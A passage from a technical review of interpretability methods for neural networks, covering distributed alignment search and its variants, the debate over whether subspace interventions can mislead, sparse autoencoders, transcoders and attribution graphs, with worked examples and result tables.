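| Only which object w is | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

For the two-equality algorithm, the best score with whole neurons was 0.73. The network therefore seems to compute both equalities in its first layer, along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. By layer 3 it has probably merged them into the answer, so neither is left to swap. The second algorithm is compatible with this one, since any network that computes both equalities also computes the first equality. With 32 neurons per layer, the second algorithm's score rose to 0.99.

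A subspace that behaves like "w = x" might still hold the two objects separately and leave the comparison to later layers. To check, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace to look for the identity of w. This rotation reached an IIA of only 0.51, so the subspace seems to hold the relation itself.

The same check had the opposite result in BERT. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. But a rotation inside that subspace isolated the identity of a word with an IIA of 0.98. The apparent entailment relation was a pair of stored words. A variable can therefore score perfectly even when a more detailed description fits almost as well.

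DAS is much faster than trying every group of neurons. It took 502 seconds, while testing all of the roughly 601 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would take 19 years at the speed Geiger and colleagues measured.

### Price ranges in Alpaca

DAS leaves the researcher to choose k. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, trying every size would take 4,096 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size as well. It rotates the whole activation and gives each rotated coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1. For a single variable the weight is roughly

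mᵢ = sigmoid((b − i)/β)

where b is a learned boundary. The intervention blends source and base values according to these weights. As training lowers β towards zero, the weights approach 1 before the boundary and 0 after it, so b becomes the number of dimensions swapped.

Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. A typical prompt was an instruction to say yes only if something cost between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no, followed by an amount. Alpaca answered 85% of such prompts correctly. They compared four algorithms, training on seven layers and every token from the amount's first digit to the end of the prompt. The table shows each algorithm's best IIA across those layers and tokens, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

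| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

An intervention can separate these algorithms. Suppose the base prompt has 7.00 dollars and a range of 2.00 to 6.00, and the source prompt has 3.00 dollars and a range of 1.00 to 4.00. Alpaca should answer "no" to the base prompt and "yes" to the source prompt. If a subspace holds "below the upper limit", replacing its base value with its source value should change the base answer to "yes", since 7.00 is already above the lower limit. If the subspace holds the range, the answer should remain "no", since 7.00 isn't between 1.00 and 4.00 either.

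The two boundary algorithms matched Alpaca about as often as Alpaca gets the task right. The midpoint and stored-range algorithms scored less than halfway between a random rotation and that level, which is good evidence against them. The results don't show whether Alpaca checks one limit or both, because the algorithm that checks both contains the one that checks a single limit. The boundary variables first appeared clearly around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the amount, and in later layers at the final token. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5–10% of the dimensions.

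Wu and colleagues then tested whether the subspaces still worked on prompts that DAS had not trained on. A rotation learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Changing the range is a demanding test because 4.00 dollars is below the first range's lower limit but above the second's, so a subspace that only sorted amounts into fixed groups would fail. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction lowered the two-limit algorithm's IIA from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" also gave 0.83, although the match failed in the top layers at the last token, where the model prepares the output word.

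They also ran the search on an untrained model with random weights, which can't do the task. It reached an IIA of 69%, little better than the 66% from always predicting the most common answer, and fell to 0% on every transfer test. Geiger and colleagues had similarly found that DAS could raise IIA in a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. A high score on training pairs is therefore weak evidence without transfer tests. Researchers dispute whether even a subspace that passes ordinary tests can be misleading.

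### Learning where to intervene

Sometimes a researcher wants to know which existing parts of a network, rather than which directions, carry a concept. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues learned a mask over the 1,640 attention heads and MLPs of LLaMA-13B in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023). The same method could select smaller units, but this would take more compute. The mask works as in Edge Pruning, but the goal is different. Patching the chosen parts should change the output in some cases and leave it unchanged in others, and Davies and colleagues call these requirements desiderata.

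Researchers looked for the parts of the model that fetch the value of x when it calculates something like x + y. Patching in these parts' activations from a prompt with different values should make the model give that prompt's answer. Patching in activations from a prompt with the same values but a minus sign should change nothing, because fetching x doesn't depend on what the model does with it.

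| Requirements used in training | Answer follows the new values | Answer ignores the new operation | Parts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values only | 93% | 11% | 10 late MLPs |
| Both | 84% | 82% | 9 heads and 1 MLP |

With only the first requirement, the mask probably selected the parts that write the finished answer, which also change with the values. The second requirement excludes them. The ten parts found with both requirements also worked for multiplication (84% and 91%), which was not in the training data. This is a small demonstration, because Davies and colleagues used only 90 training examples and scored only the first digit of each answer, but it shows how much the result of a search depends on the choice of pairs.

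Researchers usually find a subspace's location by repeating the search at every candidate location. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes training a separate DAS intervention at every layer and every position in its sentence templates. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of position within a layer by training a second transformer, which takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the original model's activations on the base and source prompts. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", this second transformer selects the last token of "Vienna" and the token "Paris", and adjusts a shared R to suit the concept. Replacing the base's values in that subspace with the source's should make the original model output "France".

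The RAVEL benchmark measures how well a method changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others. In Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 on RAVEL, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that always intervenes on the entity's last token. HyperDAS used about 2.4 times as much computation.

Some of this gain may come from the freedom to treat the source and base prompts differently rather than from better localisation. HyperDAS usually read a city's attribute from the last token of its name in the source, but inserted it at the second-to-last token in the base. If a concept has one location, reading and writing should both happen there. A version that treats the two prompts alike averaged only 76.9. Compared with the fixed position, it still did much better on cities but much worse on verbs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful search can steer the model instead of interpreting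 it, and they added several constraints to prevent this.

### The price of a hypothesis, and what a low score leaves open

All of these methods need labelled examples, and the causal ones also need pairs of inputs with a predicted answer for each pair. A program can generate these for equality or arithmetic, but people would have to write or label the pairs for a concept such as sarcasm. Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 pairs for the equality network and at least 10,000 for BERT.

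Careful design can reduce the number. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic with 1,024 training pairs. In each pair, the incoming carry differs, the digit before it and the outgoing carry are the same, and the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. Boundless DAS still selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions, far more than in Alpaca. Mueller and colleagues recommend looking for the smallest subspace that fits a hypothesis on the widest range of data, and a unit that takes up half of the residual stream doesn't localise the carry much.

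DAS also requires researchers to propose the algorithm themselves. If the score is poor, they can't tell from it what went wrong, because every test combines an algorithm with a layer, a position, a subspace size and an assumption that the variable lies along straight directions. The equality experiment illustrates this, since the right combination is known.

| Test of the equality network | IIA |
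|---|---|
| Both equalities, layer 1, intervention size 8 | 1.00 |
| The same with an intervention size of 1 | 0.88 |
| The same algorithm and layer, with whole neurons | 0.73 |
| The same algorithm, in layer 3 | 0.50 |
| The wrong variable (which object w is), in layer 1 | 0.52 |

The correct algorithm, when tested in the wrong layer, scored no better than an incorrect variable tested in the right one, so a researcher who had looked only at layer 3 would have rejected a correct explanation. Wu and colleagues report the best of several runs because gradient descent can get stuck. They add that DAS can miss a variable stored in a highly nonlinear way. Nonlinear methods brought large improvements in the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues review, but their greater flexibility also creates problems.

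The network's mistakes can lower the score too. On prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the two-limit algorithm's IIA was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on prompts it answered correctly. The algorithm always gives the right answer, so it can't predict Alpaca's errors even if Alpaca does check both limits.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by varying one choice at a time. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a method for diagnosing and improving an imperfect abstraction. It is also safer to compare several hypotheses under the same conditions than to judge one score alone. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes such a comparison for questions about which of two quantities is larger. Subspaces matched to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units changed the models' answers more than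 subspaces matched to the overall size of each quantity. This result favours the hypothesis that the models compare numbers and units separately over the one alternative tested.

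## Can changing a subspace give misleading evidence?

DAS selects a direction because swapping values along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the network may not store the variable along that direction, because a swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway that is inactive on real inputs.

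### How two idle directions can make a working one

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every real input, although raising it would push a later layer towards "are" and lowering it towards "is". Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The network gets the grammatical number it uses from elsewhere.

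Let "The key" be the base, with activation (−1, 0), and "The keys" the source, with activation (1, 0).

| Replaced with its source value | New activation | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | (1, 0) | No |
| Coordinate 2 | (−1, 0) | No |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | No |
| The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Yes, towards "are" |

Along the diagonal, the source has the value 0.71 and the base −0.71. The swap therefore adds 1.41 times the diagonal's unit vector, or (1, 1), to the base. The difference comes entirely from the coordinate that nothing reads, but the swap also changes the dormant one. Swapping from singular into plural gives (0, −1), so the diagonal behaves like a variable for number in both directions. Swapping along a direction at angle α to the first axis changes the second coordinate by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°, so a search that rewards effects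 on the output will favour the diagonal.

### The missing name and the edited fact

MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's second matrix maps 3,072 inner neurons to 768 outputs, so the inner activation can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that determines which of the two name positions the IOI circuit's name movers avoid. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among that MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then measured how much swapping activations along each direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the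 higher logit on average.

| Swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the MLP, the connected part is what remains after removing the component that the second matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that can affect the name movers' queries. Swapping along the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference, but most of this effect depends on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction has neither problem.

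Using more dimensions didn't solve the problem. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% when the researchers split each of its directions into connected and disconnected parts and swapped them as separate directions. They also repeated the one-dimensional search after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, and found a direction with an even larger effect. Whether such a direction exists therefore depends more on the MLP's position between heads that communicate than on what the MLP has learned.

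They found the same pattern in factual recall. For 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, DAS found directions in single MLPs that, when swapped, could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, for example. The effect disappeared when they swapped only the direction's connected part or the whole MLP. They also proved that for every such swap, some ROME-style weight edit changes the MLP's output at that token in the same way. In layers 20 to 35, changing one direction closely approximated real ROME edits, but not when they removed the direction's disconnected part. Weight edits can activate a dormant pathway, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing did not locate them.

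### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. Several of them had developed DAS. Their main argument uses a toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, with one input x, three hidden values and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output equals x. h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

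| Direction swapped | Hidden values | Output | Output with the connected part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 |
| Diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 |

Makelov and colleagues consider h₃ the right answer, but Wu and colleagues calculate that its connected part keeps only 20% of the effect, so it fails the test. By the same calculation, the diagonal, which is the wrong direction, keeps 40%. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the connected part to length 1. This removes the loss for both directions, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. With or without rescaling, the test can't tell the right direction from the wrong one in this network. GPT-2's MLPs have 768 outputs, so the test can use more than one connected direction there.

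They argue more broadly that real inputs produce only some of the possible activations, in this case the line (x, 0, x), and that these activations can vary along directions that later layers ignore. A faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part. They see this as a fact about the geometry of representations that a good method should be able to discover.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They regard a direction that switches 4.2% of answers as a failed search, since DAS had reached about 85% in Alpaca. In their own IOI runs, DAS scored 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also warn that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure counts about half of the preference as removed. The warning is fair, but the model's average logit difference was about 3.3, so the MLP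 direction removed about 1.5 logits, a much larger change than in that example. Makelov and colleagues had also argued in the original paper that four heads write the position signal, so changing one component will rarely switch the answer.

The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, which tested only the hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues would expect many directions to pass that test but few of them to work on other facts. The experiment shows that misleading directions exist, but it doesn't show that a DAS study with separate test data would report one.

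The two groups largely agree on the IOI measurements but disagree about which parts of a network are real. (Geiger also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the original paper, as the references of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) show.) In the two-coordinate example, one could describe the activation by its two diagonals. Each diagonal carries number and affects the output, and the two effects cancel exactly on real inputs. On this view, swapping one diagonal breaks the cancellation and reveals a real signal.

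Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is algebraically valid, but think it is unlikely to hold in a trained model. Strong signals should rarely cancel so exactly, and the same argument would imply that every MLP between two communicating heads has a role. They also think a change of coordinates shouldn't cross the boundaries between MLPs and heads, which they treat as meaningful. Wu and colleagues reply that complex networks can have several correct abstractions, and that testing more of the variables can sometimes tell them apart. The random-weight result supports Makelov and colleagues if the claim is about what the MLP has learned, but matters much less if the claim is only that a direction can control the answer.

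*Parasite Features* (2026) later extended the problem to alignment maps that link a direction separating the inputs to one steering the output, even when the two aren't perpendicular. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares swapping learned subspaces with swapping the whole activation at the same place. It notes that swapping even the validated residual-stream direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole stream, so a larger effect alone doesn't prove that a direction is misleading.

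### Activations that no input produces

Both swaps in the toy network move the activations off the line (x, 0, x). Swapping h₃ moves them farther from it than swapping the diagonal does (2.83 against 2.45), so leaving the natural range can't be what makes a swap misleading.

Grant, Han and colleagues study this more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes avoid this problem. They also measure how far activations in language models diverge from their usual distribution under Boundless DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and sparse autoencoder reconstruction.

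Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. Changing h₁ in the toy network has no effect, for instance, and neither does changing the size of a value when later layers read only its sign. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with four inputs a, b, c and d and three units that output zero instead of negative values:

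unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network outputs "class A" if any unit is active. The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to class B inputs should change the output to "class A".

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
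| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The second works through unit 1, as one of the real class A inputs does. Activity that no natural input causes can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the first altered activation still gives "A" in some contexts but in others gives a third class that no natural activation would produce there.

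To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS training objective. If a swap should produce "plural, present tense", they average the natural activations that have those two values and penalise the altered activation's distance from that average. In the Alpaca price task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, training with only a version of this term cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases, and the result transferred better to classes not used in training. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and hidden pathways may still remain.

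Other researchers change how they edit activations. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model (the kind of network behind image generators) on activations and uses it to keep edited activations realistic. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) move activations along the curved surface where natural activations lie, instead of in a straight line.

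Requiring that some prompt produce exactly the same activation would be too strict a test. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activations. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and even a tiny edit will almost always give an activation that matches none of them. This is a good reason not to infer from successful steering that a user could cause the same behaviour with a prompt, but it doesn't show that the edit used a hidden pathway.

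### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In real models, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen) therefore planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Without an intervention, the pathways are inactive on all the test prompts. Switching them off shows which successful interventions depended on them.

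Distance from natural activations at the edited location was a poor guide to which successes were misleading. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading successes thus tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, as in the toy network.

A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range on real prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

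DAS often relied on the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kind of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. On subject-verb agreement, the share of successes that did so was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Penalising unusual downstream activity in GPT-2 small reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%.

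In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the most important directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of this version's 154 successful interventions on the agreement task relied heavily on such neurons. These results suggest that the more visible kind of hidden pathway is rare in ordinary use, at least on these tasks. They provide little evidence about the less visible kind, since the same test detected at most 2.6% of those when they were planted.

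### Checks for a subspace

The residual stream is safer to search than the inside of an MLP, because no signal from earlier layers at the same position can bypass the edit. Wherever they search, researchers should train on many pairs and test on new names, facts and sentence templates.

Researchers should then swap the whole component and, separately, only the part of the subspace that later layers can read. If swapping the full subspace has a large effect but these two swaps have almost none, the effect may depend on a dormant pathway. The toy network shows that the second comparison can reject a good direction, so neither result is decisive by itself.

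It also helps to check which parts of the network write to the direction on real inputs. For the residual-stream direction in IOI, Makelov and colleagues found that only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values for the two name orders, which matches the known circuit. The MLP normally wrote little along that direction but wrote strongly along it after the swap.

To rule out general disruption, researchers can make an equally large edit somewhere it shouldn't matter. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this in Gemma 3. Edits at two neighbouring positions moved the activations about equally far from normal but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. This control can't rule out a hidden pathway that starts at only one of the positions, so limiting later neurons to their natural ranges is still a useful test.

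## How do sparse features serve as units without a prior hypothesis?

Distributed alignment search can only find variables that a researcher has already thought of. To use a sparse autoencoder, the researcher instead collects activations from ordinary text, trains this auxiliary network to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions, and only then tries to work out what each direction stands for. This can reveal a mechanism that nobody predicted, but someone still has to show that the original network uses those directions.

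### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation x, the encoder computes a list of feature activations f, and the decoder uses the list to compute an approximation x̂:

f = max(0, W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

Each column of W_D is a direction of length 1, the dictionary entry for one feature, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders like this for every attention output, MLP output and residual stream in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Each dictionary has 32,768 entries, 64 for every coordinate of the activation. According to their 2024 preprint, they set λ to 0.1 and trained on about 2 billion tokens.

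The earlier two-neuron network stores dogs at (1, 0), numbers at (−0.5, 0.87) and French at (−0.5, −0.87). To show which kinds of dictionary make this loss lower, the table gives the loss for three possible dictionaries for that network, with λ = 0.1 and no decoder offset.

| Dictionary | Dogs | Numbers | Dogs and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron, in both directions (4 entries) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
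| The three concepts (3 entries) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The three concepts and their three pairs (6 entries) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The neuron dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly but often needs two entries, which raises the penalty. The concept dictionary needs only one entry per concept, but when two concepts occur together, it represents each at half strength and so reconstructs only half of the activation. If all single concepts are equally common, and all pairs are equally common, the concept dictionary does better than the neuron dictionary on average only when fewer than about 5% of inputs contain a pair.

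The six-entry dictionary has the lowest loss. Each entry v computes max(0, 2v·x − 1), so exactly one entry is active on every input in the table. But the "dogs" entry is inactive when dogs and numbers appear together, because the entry for the pair is active instead. The loss does not favour single concepts over pairs, so a larger dictionary can have a lower loss but less natural units.

The loss also doesn't depend on the model's output. Mueller and colleagues classify sparse autoencoders as a correlational method that is popular because researchers don't have to guess the concepts in advance. To label a feature, researchers usually read the passages that activate it most strongly. This shows when the feature is active, much as a probe would, but not whether it affects later layers. To test that, they have to change fᵢ, decode the result and run the rest of the model.

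### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues built this kind of test into a circuit search. They write each activation as

x = x̂ + ε

where ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because they keep ε, the rewritten model computes exactly what the original does. Every feature at every token position becomes a node in the graph, and so does every ε. They estimate each node's indirect effect with integrated gradients over ten steps, discard nodes below a threshold, and then do the same for the edges between the remaining nodes.

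"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement and measures faithfulness by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. It leaves out the first third of each circuit because early features respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words.

| Model | Feature nodes that recover most of the behaviour | Neurons needed to recover half |
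|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | About 100 | About 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | About 500 | About 50,000 |

This comparison favors the features in two ways. An error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits' maximum faithfulness fell sharply, though removing only those from attention and MLPs reduced it less. The neurons were also a weak baseline because they were coordinates of each component's output rather than neurons inside the MLPs. Arora and colleagues closed the gap on the same four tasks by using these inner neurons and replacing integrated gradients with a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for each input.

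The features had readable labels. For "The girls that the teacher sees", the Pythia circuit contains features that detect the grammatical number of "girls" and promote matching verbs. Other features detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the number to the end of it. Gemma's circuit also has features that track a noun's number until its phrase ends. To make the circuits small enough to label, Marks and colleagues cut them to 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. At that size each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the labelled circuits are not the ones that reproduce the behaviour.

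The researchers still had to choose which behaviour to study. In a further experiment they automated that step too, by clustering passages according to how the model processes them and tracing a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. One cluster contained sequences like "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". It looked like a single skill, but its circuit combined two mechanisms: features for counting upwards, and features that recognise a repeated pattern and copy the number after it.

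*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* searches for circuits in a larger model by placing autoencoders only at intervals in the residual stream and learning a mask over their features. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

### Removing a gender cue

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier, with a procedure they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. In the Pythia version, they found a circuit of 67 features, examined what each one responds to, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. They set those 55 to zero. The table shows accuracy on balanced data, where 50% for gender means the classifier ignores it.

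| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without 55 random features | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 chosen features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

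After retraining, the repaired classifier matched one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no balanced labels. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features also damaged the main task, and accuracy on profession rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining raised it to 95.0%.

A follow-up post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task is too easy. In Pythia, removing just ten features directly after the word embeddings gave 85.6% accuracy, nearly as good as removing all 55. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training text and training a new classifier gave 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group. The post accepts that SHIFT may be a good method and objects only to using this dataset as evidence for it. SHIFT also has an advantage that these accuracies don't measure. Someone reading through a list of features may discover that the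 classifier uses gender, which they would already have to suspect before deleting gendered words. But the experiment doesn't show that sparse features capture anything more abstract than a set of words.

### Imitating the MLP instead of the activation

A drawback of using sparse autoencoder features as circuit nodes is that an edge between a feature before an MLP and one after it is valid for only one prompt. The first feature affects the second through thousands of neurons, and the size of the effect depends on everything else in the input. Even for that one prompt, a gradient only approximates the effect.

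*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation, from transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's input-output behaviour. A transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input, and its decoder predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. The features therefore replace the MLP's nonlinear step instead of sitting on either side of it. One transcoder feature connects to a later one through the residual stream. The weight of that connection is the dot product of the first feature's decoder direction and the second's encoder direction, so it is the same on every prompt. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoder features are also easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders.

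Ordinary transcoders still produce long chains, because a model often strengthens the same concept over several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use at Anthropic, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ aₖ, for k = 1 to l

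Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, Eₗ is the encoder, and Dₖₗ is the decoder from features at layer k to the MLP output at layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. In an 18-layer test model, cross-layer transcoders shortened the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

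Shorter paths are easier to read but may not be the ones the network uses. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tests this on a toy network that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps with the same output. If A causes B and B causes C, the feature for A can write the outputs of B and C directly. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because one feature is active instead of three. The post also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is the main reason their graphs need testing.

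### Attribution graphs

Replacing the real MLP outputs with the transcoder's outputs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original gets right with less than 80% confidence. This result is impressive for such a drastic substitution, but the replacement model is still too inaccurate to explain a particular answer.

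For each prompt they therefore build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run, and add the transcoder's error at every layer and position as an error node. The local model then gives exactly the original output. Its only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's threshold, so the effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

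A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w the total weight of all paths between the two that pass through no other feature. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.7 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 1.4 to that feature's input. A feature's whole input is the sum of its incoming edges. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. With their usual settings this removes about nine in ten nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

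Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In their introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped features with similar meanings by hand to produce a graph in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to the answer without passing through "Texas".

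The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether it also held for Haiku. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku output other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made Haiku output something other than a capital. The researchers then took the "California" features from the same prompt written about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features in their place, Haiku output "Sacramento".

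That last test is close to an interchange intervention on a variable called "state", except that the researchers didn't have to propose the variable first. It is less controlled, though, because they inhibit features by pushing them to a negative multiple of their normal activation and choose how strongly to activate the new ones. Replacing Texas with somewhere that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. Their procedure also holds activations before a chosen layer at preset values, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, so they give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

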